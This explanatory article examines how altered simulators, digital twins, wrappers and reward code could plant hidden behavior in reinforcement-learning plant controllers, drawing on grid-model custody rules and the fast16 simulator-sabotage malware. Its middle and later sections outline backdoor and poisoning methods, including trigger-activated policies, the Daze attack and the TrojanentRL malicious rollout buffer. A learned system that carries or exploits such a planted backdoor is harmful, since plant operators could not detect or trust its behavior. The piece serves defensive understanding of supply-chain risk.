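# Tampered simulators, digital twins and reward code as ways to plant hidden behavior in learned controllers

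## How do simulators, digital twins and reward functions shape a learned controller?

A controller is the part of an industrial plant that reads measurements, such as a temperature or a liquid level, and sets valves, pumps and heaters in response. Engineers design most controllers by hand. The standard design is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes each correction from the gap between a measured value and its target. A learned controller, or policy, does the same job with a trained function, usually a neural network. The training method is often reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize the sum of a numerical reward over time.

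Engineers usually run the trials in a simulator rather than on the plant itself. The simulator is software that computes the plant's next state from its current state and the control action. Engineers also write a reward function, the code that scores each step of training. What the controller learns depends on both, so a person who alters either one can change how the controller later behaves on the real plant without touching the plant, its sensors or its data.

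### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually write a control task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. A water tank with one valve is a simple example that has all five.

The state of the tank is the level error x, the height of the water above its target, so x is negative when the level is too low. The action is the valve action u, which lets water in when positive and out when negative. Under the tank's dynamics, the next error is x + b·u, where the valve gain b is the change in level per unit of valve action. In the real tank, b = 1. The reward at every step is −(x² + 0.01·u²), which penalizes a wrong level heavily and valve movement lightly. Later rewards are weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and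 1, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t before it is added to the sum.

A policy for the tank gives a valve action for every possible error. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, stress the difference between such a rule and a fixed list of moves. The rule still works when a disturbance pushes the plant off its expected path. (Process engineers often minimize a cost where computer scientists maximize a reward. The two differ only in sign.)

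The best policy for the tank can be worked out on paper. Write −P·x² for the highest total reward that any policy can collect from a starting error x. Then

P·x² = the minimum over u of [ x² + 0.01·u² + γ·P·(x + b·u)² ].

The first two terms are the penalty for the present step, and the last term is the penalty for all later steps. The sum is smallest when u = −k·x, with k = γ·b·P / (0.01 + γ·b²·P). For b = 1 and γ close to 1, P is about 1.01 and k is about 0.99. If the level is 2 units too high, the valve action is −1.98 and an error of 0.02 remains after one step. The total penalty for the episode is about 4.04, whereas taking no valve action would add a penalty of 4 at every step.

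Small edits to the reward or the discount factor give a different controller. If the designer raises the weight on valve movement from 0.01 to 1, k falls to 0.62 and the level takes several steps to return. With γ = 0 the valve never moves, because the reward penalizes movement immediately but the error shrinks only at the next step.

If training goes well, a learning algorithm gets close to the same k without this formula, by trying valve actions in the simulator and shifting the policy toward those that earn higher rewards. That k depends on the simulator's b, the weight in the reward code and the chosen γ. The real tank's b affects k only if someone put that value into the simulator.

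Industrial tasks have the same parts, but more of each. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a controllable heat store supply the network.

| Part | Toy tank | Heating network of Lademann and colleagues |
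|---|---|---|
| State | Level error x | Storage temperatures, heat and electricity demand, status and runtime of the machines, energy prices |
| Action | Valve action u | One of three settings for each of the four units, every 180 seconds |
| Dynamics | Next error = x + b·u | A physical model of the network and its local control logic, in the modeling language Modelica |
| Reward | −(x² + 0.01·u²) | Energy and maintenance costs, plus weighted penalties for temperature deviations, switch-ons and short runtimes |
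| Discounting | γ | A factor found by search, along with other training settings |

The reward involves the most judgment. A missed temperature target or a worn machine has no market price, so someone must decide how many euros to assign to each. The Darmstadt team used the factory's existing rule-based controller as a reference for choosing realistic weights. An outsider reading the finished reward code would need to know the reasoning behind the weights to tell whether they are right.

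### Why the training happens in simulation

Developers usually build or buy a simulator, write the reward function, train the policy, test it in simulation and only then connect it to the plant. Starting in software is cheaper and safer. A policy acts more or less at random at the start of training, and Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smart control, real impact* that every trial in a working plant carries operational risk and expense.

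Training in simulation also saves time. The Darmstadt controller trained on episodes of seven simulated days, each with 3,360 decisions at one every 180 seconds. The real network could supply only 52 such episodes a year. A simulator can also start an episode in any state, including the rare ones where a controller's mistakes would matter most and where a well-controlled plant spends very little time. The Darmstadt team drew the initial storage temperatures from preset ranges to give the policy varied experience, but on the real network they had to accept whatever conditions prevailed when an experiment began.

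Some methods keep learning after deployment. Bloor and colleagues describe one for bioprocesses that trains a policy extensively on an approximate model, then lets it adapt to the real process. The policy's starting behavior still comes from the approximate model.

A policy trained in simulation learns the simulator's faults along with its physics. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark study of industrial control, warns that a policy in training may exploit unforeseen aspects of the simulation or the reward function. One common remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy tolerates model error. For the tank, they might draw a new value of b between 0.8 and 1.2 for each episode. This protects against a somewhat inaccurate parameter but gives no assurance against an effect the equation omits,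 such as a leak. Bloor and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty within a known model structure from doubt about whether the structure is right.

The Darmstadt case shows how large a mismatch between simulator and plant can be without any reported tampering. Engineers calibrated the simulator on measurements from the real network, but over a two-day check its totals still differed from the measured ones by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues read as a sign of unresolved model mismatch or measurement error. The controller ran stably on the real network but performed markedly worse than in simulation. Such gaps are common and do not by themselves point to an attacker.

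### Models, shadows and twins

Vendors and researchers often call the simulator behind a learned controller a digital twin. The term has no settled meaning: Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found no agreed definition. The most widely used distinction comes from Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, who reviewed the manufacturing literature and sorted systems by how closely the digital object and the physical one are integrated. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) puts the distinction in terms of automated data flow:

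- A digital model has no automated data flow in either direction. A design drawing of a car is an example.
- A digital shadow receives data automatically from the physical system, as a car's digital dashboard does.
- A digital twin receives data and also sends data back, so that a change in the digital object changes the physical one.

For the tank, a digital model would be the line x + b·u, with b typed in by an engineer from the valve's data sheet. It becomes a digital shadow when a program re-estimates b every night from the measured levels, and a digital twin when the same program also sends settings to the valve.

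In practice, people use the term more loosely. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, observe that digital shadows are often labeled as twins, and Kritzinger and colleagues found that literature on full twins was scarce compared with work on digital models and shadows. For training a controller, the simulator's tie to one particular plant matters more than the flow of data back to that plant. In this working sense, a digital twin is a simulator of one particular plant that is kept up to date with measurements from it, whether or not the simulator can also send commands.

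A twin's connection to the plant makes it a better place to train a controller than a generic model, but people may also trust it more than they should because of that connection. Voas and colleagues describe twins as computer files, or collections of files, that software can read, change and send to others. Even if the b in the tank's twin came from last night's measurements, any program or person with write access to the file can replace it.

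### Controllers already at work

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column in Japan that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of plant control systems, announced with the chemical company JSR that a learned controller had run the column for 35 consecutive days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The JSR unit that owned the plant became ENEOS Materials that April. Before the learned controller, operators set two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Donepudi and colleagues, who include Yokogawa staff, report that in simulation it learned stable control of complex processes within about 30 iterations.

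The companies went from simulator to plant in stages. The algorithm learned in a simulated version of the column, and engineers then checked the controller against past and live operating data. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report that Yokogawa sponsored, operators next spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand. The controller moved the valves itself only after that review, and it did so within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold.

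Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing, with 40% less steam use than under manual control. By the 2026 report, it had been running for more than four years. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, called reward function design the key to reinforcement learning. None of these accounts includes the reward function.

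The public accounts also differ on how the simulator was built. The 2022 announcement says the plant model was built from design information. Control Global describes a dynamic simulator built with actual plant data. Donepudi and colleagues, explaining the general procedure for the product, say that software generates the simulator from two years of process history. The accounts differ on the controller too. The 2023 announcement says the same controller stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, reports that a new, more stable version started up after a shutdown in April 2022. These statements may well be compatible, and the companies may hold complete records, but a reader cannot use the public accounts to reconstruct the controller's provenance, the record of who made it, from what, and who changed it since.

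During the case study's 35-day run, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller was working properly. More generally, Lademann and colleagues note that a good learned controller can operate quite differently from the rule-based one it replaces. Strange behavior is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and operators who have learned to trust a strange but successful controller may be slower to question it.

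In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a newer, larger deployment, in which several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running the acid gas removal section of an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator it had built of the plant, then evaluated their reliability before connecting them to the existing control system. In the first results, the section used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less electricity, though detailed evaluation was still under way. These figures come from the vendor, as do most of those for the Japanese column. The Darmstadt network is a research installation whose team had no product to sell, and only that team discusses at length how the results fell short of simulation. Lademann and colleagues add that most published studies of such controllers test them only in simulation.

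### Where an alteration enters

Poisoning means altering anything used in training so that the trained controller behaves as the attacker wishes. The poisoned controller may be slightly wrong all the time, or it may have a backdoor, which is a planted behavior that stays dormant until a chosen observation or plant condition, called the trigger, activates it. A backdoored tank controller would hold the level correctly and open the valve fully only when the trigger appeared. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) formally state the attacker's two aims in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. The controller should take the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger is present, and otherwise perform about as well as an unpoisoned controller.

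To plant hidden behavior, an attacker can change the dynamics in the simulator's code, either everywhere or only under some condition. In a digital twin, the attacker can leave the equations alone and change a parameter such as b. A smaller b in the twin would train the controller to move the valve further for the same error. In the reward code, the attacker can change a weight or add a term.

The training environment consists of the simulator and the software around it, which passes actions in and observations out. Different people may control the simulator and the reward code. Rathbun and colleagues note that many simulators, including the widely used robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive actions and return states, while the user's code computes the reward. A dishonest simulator supplier might therefore never see the reward function. Rathbun and colleagues built an attack,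 called Daze, that works without seeing it.

None of these alterations shows up in the plant's logged data. Suppose the tank's operator pulls a year of records from before the learned controller was installed. The sensors worked and the archive is complete. Apart from sensor noise, every row follows next error = x + u, so anyone who estimates b from the rows gets 1. The rows would be identical whether the simulator file contained b = 1, some other number, or a rule that changes b in one rare situation, so this check confirms that the plant data are accurate but doesn't show whether the simulator was altered.

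An engineer can learn about the simulator from such records only by also running it from the same states with the same actions and comparing its predictions with what the plant did. This comparison is called model validation, and it is separate from inspecting the data. It cannot test the reward function, since a plant has levels, flows and temperatures but no reward for a sensor to measure.

Records from after deployment are a little more informative because they contain the learned controller's own actions. A bad gain, for example, may appear in them as a level that swings or settles slowly. But the records of a controller with a backdoor can look just like those of a sound controller until the trigger occurs.

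## Who builds, keeps and changes the models that controllers are trained on?

An operator cannot tell from plant records alone whether someone altered a simulator, so they also need to know who has had the chance to alter it. Several parties may handle even the toy tank's valve gain b. The valve maker publishes a figure in a data sheet, an engineering contractor types it into a model of the tank, a software vendor's program re-estimates it from measurements, and a machine learning team copies the result into a training environment. Any of them can change b, by mistake or on purpose, and the next may receive only a file with no record of its history.

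Power grids have the most formal rules for these handovers because hundreds of companies must contribute to one shared model. In other fields, contracts and habit govern most handovers.

### Grid models

Grid planners build simulation models of the network to check, for example, whether it would stay stable after a fault. They did not build these models for reinforcement learning, but a team that wants to train a grid controller on realistic dynamics would probably start with them.

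In North America, an equipment maker usually starts such a model by describing how its inverter or turbine behaves. The power station's owner adds the settings for the site and sends the model to two planning organizations, a transmission planner and a planning coordinator. The coordinator then supplies models of its whole area for the interconnection-wide case, a single model of all the areas whose grids run in step.

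The standard behind this chain is MOD-032, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a revised version in February 2026. According to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), those who must supply data include 1,834 generator owners, 341 transmission owners and 299 distribution providers. The data goes to 208 transmission planners and 62 planning coordinators. One company can hold several of these roles. FERC estimated that the revision would require each generator owner to spend eight hours a year on review and record keeping.

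NERC's *Data for Power System Modeling and Analysis* (2025), a late draft of the revised standard, requires planners to set the data format, the level of detail and a schedule for collecting data at least once every 13 months. Owners whose data have not changed may send a written confirmation instead of a new file. As proof of compliance, owners can keep email records or postal receipts that show the recipient and date. A planner can raise a technical concern about the data in writing, and the owner then has 90 days to correct the data or give a technical reason for keeping them.

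These records show that a file went from one company to another on a certain day. They don't have to show who edited the file before it left, or whether the copy inside the planner's case still matches the file that was sent. If someone altered the planner's copy in March, the owner could truthfully confirm in April that its own data had not changed. The draft's four requirements mention no signature, checksum or log of edits. NERC has separate cybersecurity standards, and companies may well keep better records than MOD-032 requires.

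Whether planners can read a model depends on its type. A standard library model has a published structure, and the owner supplies only the parameters. A user-defined model can contain any code its author writes. Planners who accept user-defined models must at least require documentation and instructions for setup and use, but they need not require source code. NERC also keeps a list of models it considers unacceptable. In the *ERO Unacceptable Models List* (2025), NERC explains that a list of acceptable models would be hard to maintain. An owner can still submit a listed model with a technical justification.

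Many makers of inverters and other power electronics don't release their source code. They deliver their control models as compiled libraries, often Windows dynamic-link libraries (DLLs), which contain machine code that a simulator can run but an engineer can't easily read. *EMT modelling and simulation of grid following converters in Modelica* (2026) explains that vendors do this to protect their intellectual property, and that each library typically works only with a particular commercial simulator. Two engineering bodies, IEEE and CIGRE, have defined a common interface that lets the same DLL run in different simulators, but its code remains just as hard to read.

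A closed model also depends on its maker's continued support. A companion standard, MOD-026, requires owners of certain equipment to supply detailed electromagnetic models, but exempts older facilities whose manufacturers no longer support such models. Six American grid operators objected that the exemption shifts the modeling work to planners, who lack the knowledge and access to do it. NERC replied that owners without the manufacturer's help would have to deliberately stress their own equipment to build a model, and that planners could use generic models with parameters from similar sites. FERC sided with NERC, noting that owners must document the loss of support. The model a planner uses for such a plant may therefore come from someone who has never seen the equipment's design.

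### When the grid operator demands source code

Australia gives its grid operator more access to model code. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the rules of the national electricity market, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs it. Under AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Generating System Model Guidelines) Rule 2017 No. 11* (2017), plant owners supply encrypted models, and AEMO also receives unencrypted source code where its guidelines require it.

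AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) set different rules for RMS models, which track averaged voltages and currents, and electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, which track the waveform itself. For RMS models, AEMO requires the source code of every element that affects the plant's dynamic response, including the supervisory controls. Comments in the code must identify its main components, and models for PSS®E, the Siemens simulator that AEMO uses for these studies, may not rely on auxiliary or linking files. AEMO wrote these rules mainly so that models would work together, but the rules also leave fewer places for code that a reader would not think to check.

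Makers may compile or encrypt the commercially sensitive parts of EMT models. AEMO recommends EMT models that embed the actual code from the plant's hardware, encrypted if the maker wishes. Such a model may be the most faithful one available and also the hardest to inspect. Since July 2024, makers have had to supply compiled code as a DLL with a readable interface, so an engineer can see which values go in and out but not how the code processes them. A maker that wants to keep a control gain secret can let users multiply it by a factor of their choice without showing them its value.

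A readable RMS model gives AEMO a partial check on a closed EMT model of the same plant. The guidelines call for comparing the two models, whose responses should differ by less than 10% after a small step change. Larger differences are normal after a severe disturbance, especially on timescales shorter than one AC cycle. Both models usually come from the same applicant, so an early error or alteration could affect both.

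AEMO's rules create a better record of model versions than MOD-032 does. According to AEMO's *Modelling requirements*, applicants submit one package at least three months before commissioning and a second, validated package within three months after the final tests. After that, owners must send corrections when they learn their information is wrong or out of date. Each EMT model must include its release version and the hardware firmware version it represents. A September 2025 update to the guidelines was to make only small changes, according to AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines (PSMG) and Data Sheets Consultation* (2025).

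AEMO gives its staff access to the models only where their work requires it, and people outside AEMO see less. In its 2018 *PSMG Draft Determination and Report*, AEMO wrote that it alone was entitled to source code and that other eligible companies would get "black-boxed" models. The 2023 guidelines allow some release of source code, subject to restrictions in the electricity rules. A company that trains a controller for an Australian power station could still easily end up with a model whose source code is available to AEMO but not to the company.

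EMTHub's *IEEE P3743 Introduction*, written for an IEEE standards project, calls maintaining a repository of grid and inverter models "presently an ad hoc process". The project plans a curated repository that would include versioning, vendors' DLLs and parameter sets.

### Process-plant models

Refineries and chemical plants do not have to combine their models into a regional case, so they have no equivalent of MOD-032, and who holds each model depends mostly on contracts. An engineering contractor typically designs the plant in a commercial process simulator, a program with ready-made models of columns, pumps, heat exchangers and fluids. The contractor's engineers connect the equipment models into a flowsheet and enter the plant's dimensions and operating conditions.

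The contractor or the control system vendor may later build a dynamic version for an operator-training simulator. The simulator is a copy of the control room connected to a simulated plant, where operators practice start-ups and emergencies. The dynamic version already reproduces how the plant changes over time, so it is a convenient starting point for training a controller.

These models are usually shared as project files in the simulator vendor's own format. Voas and colleagues observe that modeling applications generally use proprietary representations and often closely guarded algorithms. For the tank, an engineer with a license could open the project and read b, but not the code that computes the next level from it. The plant's engineers control the project file, but the vendor controls the program, so a software update could change the file's results even if nobody had edited the file.

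Approval requirements also vary. Many plants have a management-of-change procedure, under which engineers review any change to equipment or control logic in advance, but the procedure may not cover simulation models. If it doesn't, an engineer who needs approval to replace a valve might be able to change that valve's gain in the simulator without approval.

After handover, the plant and its model tend to diverge. Operators replace valves, heat exchangers foul and control engineers adjust settings, while the contractor that built the model has moved on to another project. Voas and colleagues point out that a metal part can develop hairline cracks with use, but its digital twin stays the same unless someone updates it. Suppose the tank's owner installs a larger valve with b = 1.25 and the simulator still uses b = 1. When the real level is 2 units too high, a controller trained in that simulator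 still moves the valve by −1.98, which leaves the level about 0.48 units too low.

The file alone may not show whether a wrong value of b came from an oversight or from sabotage. Without a change log, an investigator would have to ask the people involved, some of whom may have left. A model built after the plant also has gaps from the start. Voas and colleagues give the example of purchased software, whose source code the customer cannot see and so cannot copy into the twin.

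Sometimes one supplier both builds the simulator and trains the controllers in it, as Yokogawa did at the Aramco gas plant. This removes a handover in which files could be lost or altered, but it also removes a point where a second company would naturally look at them.

### Exchange formats

Companies that use different simulators need a way to exchange models. The most common open standard for this is the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), which the non-profit Modelica Association maintains. A simulation tool exports a model as a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), a zip archive that contains a readable description of the model's variables and parameters and usually one or more compiled libraries that do the calculations. The exporter can include C source code but does not have to.

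If the contractor exported the tank as an FMU, the training team's software would unpack the archive and read the description, which lists a level error x, a valve action u and a parameter b with the value 1. It would then load the compiled library, pass in a value for u, run one step of simulated time and read back the new x. The equation x + b·u is inside the library, so an engineer who opens the description sees b = 1 but cannot tell from it whether the library uses b as expected and follows the same equation at every level.

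Unless the importing tool isolates it, an FMU's compiled library runs with the same permissions as the tool, so a malicious FMU could do more than return wrong levels. The description has fields for an author, a version and a date, which help honest colleagues track versions. Anyone who can edit the archive can rewrite these fields, so they are weak evidence of provenance without a separate signature.

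Modelica, the language of the Darmstadt heating model, is easier to inspect. Engineers write a model as text, in equations close to those in a textbook, so a reviewer can compare two versions line by line. The Modelica Standard Library is free and comes with its source code. But some commercial vendors encrypt their libraries, and a Modelica model can call compiled code from elsewhere. For example, *EMT modelling and simulation of grid following converters in Modelica* describes bringing vendors' controller DLLs into Modelica through the IEEE and CIGRE interface. A reviewer of such a model could read the equations of the surrounding grid but not the controller's code.

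Neither FMI nor Modelica comes with an authority that approves changes to models, so the company that receives a model file has to decide whether to accept a new version, and on what evidence.

### Reinforcement learning environments

A training environment is often a small Python package. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library, defines the usual interface, with a reset function that starts an episode and a step function that takes an action and returns the next observation and the reward. An environment for the tank would need only a few dozen lines, containing both its dynamics and its reward. The maintainer of such a package therefore controls both, unlike the simulator supplier in the case Rathbun and colleagues describe.

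Developers also put environments inside wrappers, short pieces of code that rescale observations, limit actions or adjust rewards. Wrappers are useful and common, but a review of only the simulator file would miss changes made in them. A wrapper that multiplied every valve action by 0.8 would have the same effect on the tank's level as changing b from 1 to 0.8, and the simulator file would still contain b = 1.

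According to *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025), practitioners take code or trained models from public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, add libraries, wrappers and configuration files, run the training and package the result. They change as little as possible, because even small edits to the architecture or training code can noticeably reduce performance. The paper adds that users treat parts such as the rollout buffer, which stores recent experience for the learning algorithm, as black boxes and seldom inspect them. The evidence for these habits comes from earlier machine learning papers rather than a new survey, so it is uncertain how well the description fits industrial control teams.

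Publishing a package's source code protects users only if someone reads it. To show what could happen if nobody did, Vyas and colleagues built a malicious rollout buffer, which they call TrojanentRL. Every policy trained with it acquires a backdoor, so a user who retrained from scratch with the same buffer would get the backdoor again. They tested the attack on six Atari video games rather than on industrial systems, but industrial teams can use the same kinds of training library.

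Vyas and colleagues date the infection to when the bad component enters the project, before training begins. A complete log of the training run would therefore not be enough for an operator to find the cause. The operator would also need a list of every component and its exact version. This list is easy to make at the time but hard to reconstruct later, because a fresh installation may fetch newer versions of packages unless someone has fixed the version numbers.

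The maintainers of an open-source project approve its changes, and public package indexes generally publish new versions without reviewing the code. This lack of review is a bigger problem on environment hubs, where developers share ready-made training environments. A user may know the publisher only by an account name, and a copy uploaded under a similar name can look much like the original.

Cloud training services are another custodian. A customer sends its environment and reward code to the service, which runs the training and returns the neural network weights. The customer cannot tell from the weights whether the service ran that exact code, or which versions of the other components it used.

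### What NIST advises about trusting a digital twin

The NIST report by Voas and colleagues covers digital twins of all kinds, from ships to surgical robots. It defines trust as the probability that actual behavior matches intended behavior in a fixed context, environment and moment, and lists 14 considerations that affect it. The list is guidance based on expert judgment and includes no measurements of how often twins go wrong. The report mentions training AI systems on simulated conditions only in passing.

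Counterfeiting is the consideration closest to deliberate sabotage. Voas and colleagues suggest that whoever publishes a twin also publish a hash, a short value computed from the file, so that users can check it against the hash of their own copy. Since an attacker might alter the web page that displays the hash, they also suggest recording it on a blockchain or keeping identical copies of the twin in separate places, such as offline backups. A matching hash shows that the user's copy is the file that was published, but the hash will also match if b was already wrong at publication.

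A twin that learns from its plant poses a further difficulty because its file is supposed to change. Voas and colleagues distinguish a twin's definition, which describes a type of object, from an instance, which represents one particular object. For the tank, the definition would be the equation x + b·u with b left open, and the instance would hold last night's estimate of b. A published hash suits the definition, which should rarely change, but the nightly values of b need something else, such as a log of when each value arrived and which program or person wrote it.

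Definitions can also build on one another, so tampering with one may corrupt others. If fifty tank models use the same valve definition, whoever maintains that definition has some control over all fifty, perhaps without appearing in any of their records.

Voas and colleagues say it is unclear which methods would best demonstrate that a twin is correct. They mention the option of regarding the twin as untestable and treating it as the "oracle", the standard for judging everything else. This would be a poor choice for a twin that trains a controller, since nobody would then question the twin. Their suggestion that two teams independently build twins of the same object and compare the outputs is more useful here, but the comparison loses much of its value if both teams start from the same vendor library.

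### Weaknesses in the simulation software

A person can also gain access to a model through the program that runs it. Security advisories for engineering simulation packages have described file-reading flaws that could let an attacker run code on an engineer's computer when the engineer opens a malformed model file. Companies that exchange models open one another's files routinely, and the same computer may hold many other models.

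Old software adds to the problem. AEMO is moving from version 34 of PSS®E to version 36. In its factsheet on the move, it notes that Siemens ended support for version 34 in October 2024 and that the version's automation features depend on Python 2.7, which is obsolete and a security risk. The move is slow because every model has to be moved too. AEMO began requiring source code for both versions in August 2025 and expects to finish the transition by the first quarter of 2027. Because AEMO holds the source code, it can recompile the models itself, whereas a planner with only a compiled library would have to wait for a new one from the maker, which may no longer exist.

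Vyas and colleagues cite similar weaknesses in general-purpose software, including a malicious package that replaced a genuine component in test builds of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. These cases show that attackers have tampered with shared components, though none of them involved a reinforcement learning environment.

The table lists the main gap in custody for each kind of artifact.

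| Artifact | Who can change it | Who approves changes | Can the user read the source? | Custody gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model under MOD-032 | Equipment maker, plant owner, planners | Planners, who can question the data in writing | Yes for library models, often not for user-defined ones | Receipts show delivery, but not who edited the file or whether later copies match |
| Grid model held by AEMO | Equipment maker, plant owner | AEMO and the local network company | AEMO can read RMS models; EMT models may be compiled | Other users may get only a closed version |
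| Process-plant model | Contractor, simulator vendor, plant engineers | Depends on contracts and plant procedures | Parameters yes, the simulator's own code usually no | After handover, often nobody has the job of keeping it up to date |
| FMU | Exporter, or anyone who can edit the archive | The receiving company, if it has a procedure | Only if the exporter includes it | The readable description may not match the compiled library |
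| Modelica library | Its author, or anyone with write access to a copy | The library's maintainers, then the receiving company | Usually, unless the vendor encrypts it | Readable equations may call closed code |
| Open-source training environment | Maintainers of the package and of everything it depends on | The maintainers of each project | Usually | Users can read the code but seldom do |
| Cloud training run | Customer and service operator | The customer, for its own code only | Own code yes, the service's software usually no | The returned weights do not show which code ran |

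## Has engineering simulation software been sabotaged, and how realistic is the threat to controllers?

At least one group has built malware to sabotage engineering simulators. The malware, fast16, changed the simulation program while it was running, without altering the model files, so an engineer could load a correct model and still get a wrong answer. The security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16 in April 2026, but the malware's files have timestamps from 2005.

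The name "fast16" had been public since April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), one tool contained a list of drivers (low-level software components) that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. Some entries were instructions to pull back. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

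The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that someone uploaded a sample of Fast16 in October 2017 to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Almost none of them flagged it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose. He said in NPR's 2026 radio program *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* that his colleague Vitaly Kamluk took the code apart in about two weeks and then had several AI models check the work.

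### What the code does

The main component of fast16 is a driver that checks programs against a set of rules as the computer reads them from disk. If a program matches, the driver changes some of its instructions in memory. The file on disk is unchanged, so an engineer who checked the disk from a clean computer would find that the file's hash still matched the one the vendor published.

The driver has 101 rules. Most redirect the program's flow, but one inserts a block of arithmetic that rescales numbers in three of the program's internal arrays. SentinelOne turned the rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The closest matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and other violent events, PKPM, a Chinese program for structural design, and MOHID, which models water systems.

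Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis, appeared within days. It explains that the inserted arithmetic tracks a run's progress and changes nothing until the run reaches a set stage. From then on, it leaves some values alone and alters others according to a fixed curve, regardless of what the simulated physics would have produced. Reversemode suspected that LS-DYNA was the target but had no solid evidence, and could not identify the process being simulated.

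Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. Symantec also found that the tampering acts only in full-scale simulations of high-explosive detonations, so an engineer who tested an infected copy of LS-DYNA on a car crash would have seen nothing wrong. The tampering rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of one of the two programs.

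Symantec did not confirm PKPM or MOHID as targets, though it noted that some patterns might belong to other simulation programs. The Chinese security company Antiy nevertheless treats all three of SentinelOne's candidates as actual targets. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* also describes the numerical changes as tiny, often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. That conflicts with Symantec's reading of the code, in which some outputs fall gradually to a small fraction of their true value.

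Fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the same network, but not to outside networks. SentinelOne points out that engineers could have exposed the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a separate system. But a second computer on the same network would probably have had the malware too and given the same wrong result, which Guerrero-Saade called "the right wrong answer".

### Who wrote it, against whom, and did it work?

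The code does not identify its author. The wording of the leaked NSA list suggests that the agency knew what fast16 was and did not want its operators to interfere. SentinelOne also found version-control markers typical of older Unix programmers, which it associates with government or military work. These clues make a state author likely but don't establish which state. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls fast16 "probably US in origin", while Zetter writes that the United States, Israel or another ally likely created it. The NSA and the CIA neither confirmed nor denied involvement when NPR asked.

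The kind of target is much clearer, because the code checks for it. Symantec concludes from the models and materials involved that the attackers wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research. The country has to be inferred. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran, where academic publications show both programs were in use. He could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

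Nobody has shown publicly what fast16 achieved. Guerrero-Saade is sure its developers deployed it, since otherwise he could not have found it. But Zetter suggests that someone from the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the sample, so it need not have come from a victim's computer. The malware's groups of rules are better evidence of use. The attackers seem to have added support for an older build after a newer one, and Symantec suggests that users had gone back to the older version when their results looked odd. If so, the malware was running, and the victims had noticed a problem without finding its cause. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and the inference depends on the order of the rules reflecting the order in which the attackers wrote them.

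Analysts changed their views of fast16's purpose within a few weeks as they learned more. Reversemode guessed it made a material look stronger than it was, so that a finished product would fail. SentinelOne thought the errors might slow research, wear out engineered systems or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Symantec's findings best fit the idea of slowing research, because lower outputs could make a sound design look like a failure. Albright highly doubts that the faulty calculations reached real systems. He expects they wasted the engineers' time and money and lowered morale.

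Analysts also disagree about how far fast16 preceded Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. SentinelOne puts the gap at five years or more, counting to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zetter dates Stuxnet's release to 2007 and some of its preparations to 2005, which makes the two roughly contemporary. Unlike Stuxnet, which interfered with the controllers of running machines, fast16 interfered with calculations that engineers made long before there was a machine to control.

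### From misled engineers to trained controllers

Fast16 proves that someone thought engineering simulators were worth attacking and had the skill to do it. No one published an analysis of it for about two decades, even though a copy was on a malware-scanning site for more than eight of those years. Its intended victims were engineers, who would read the falsified results and decide what to do next. No controller learned from those results, so Fast16 is not a case of poisoning.

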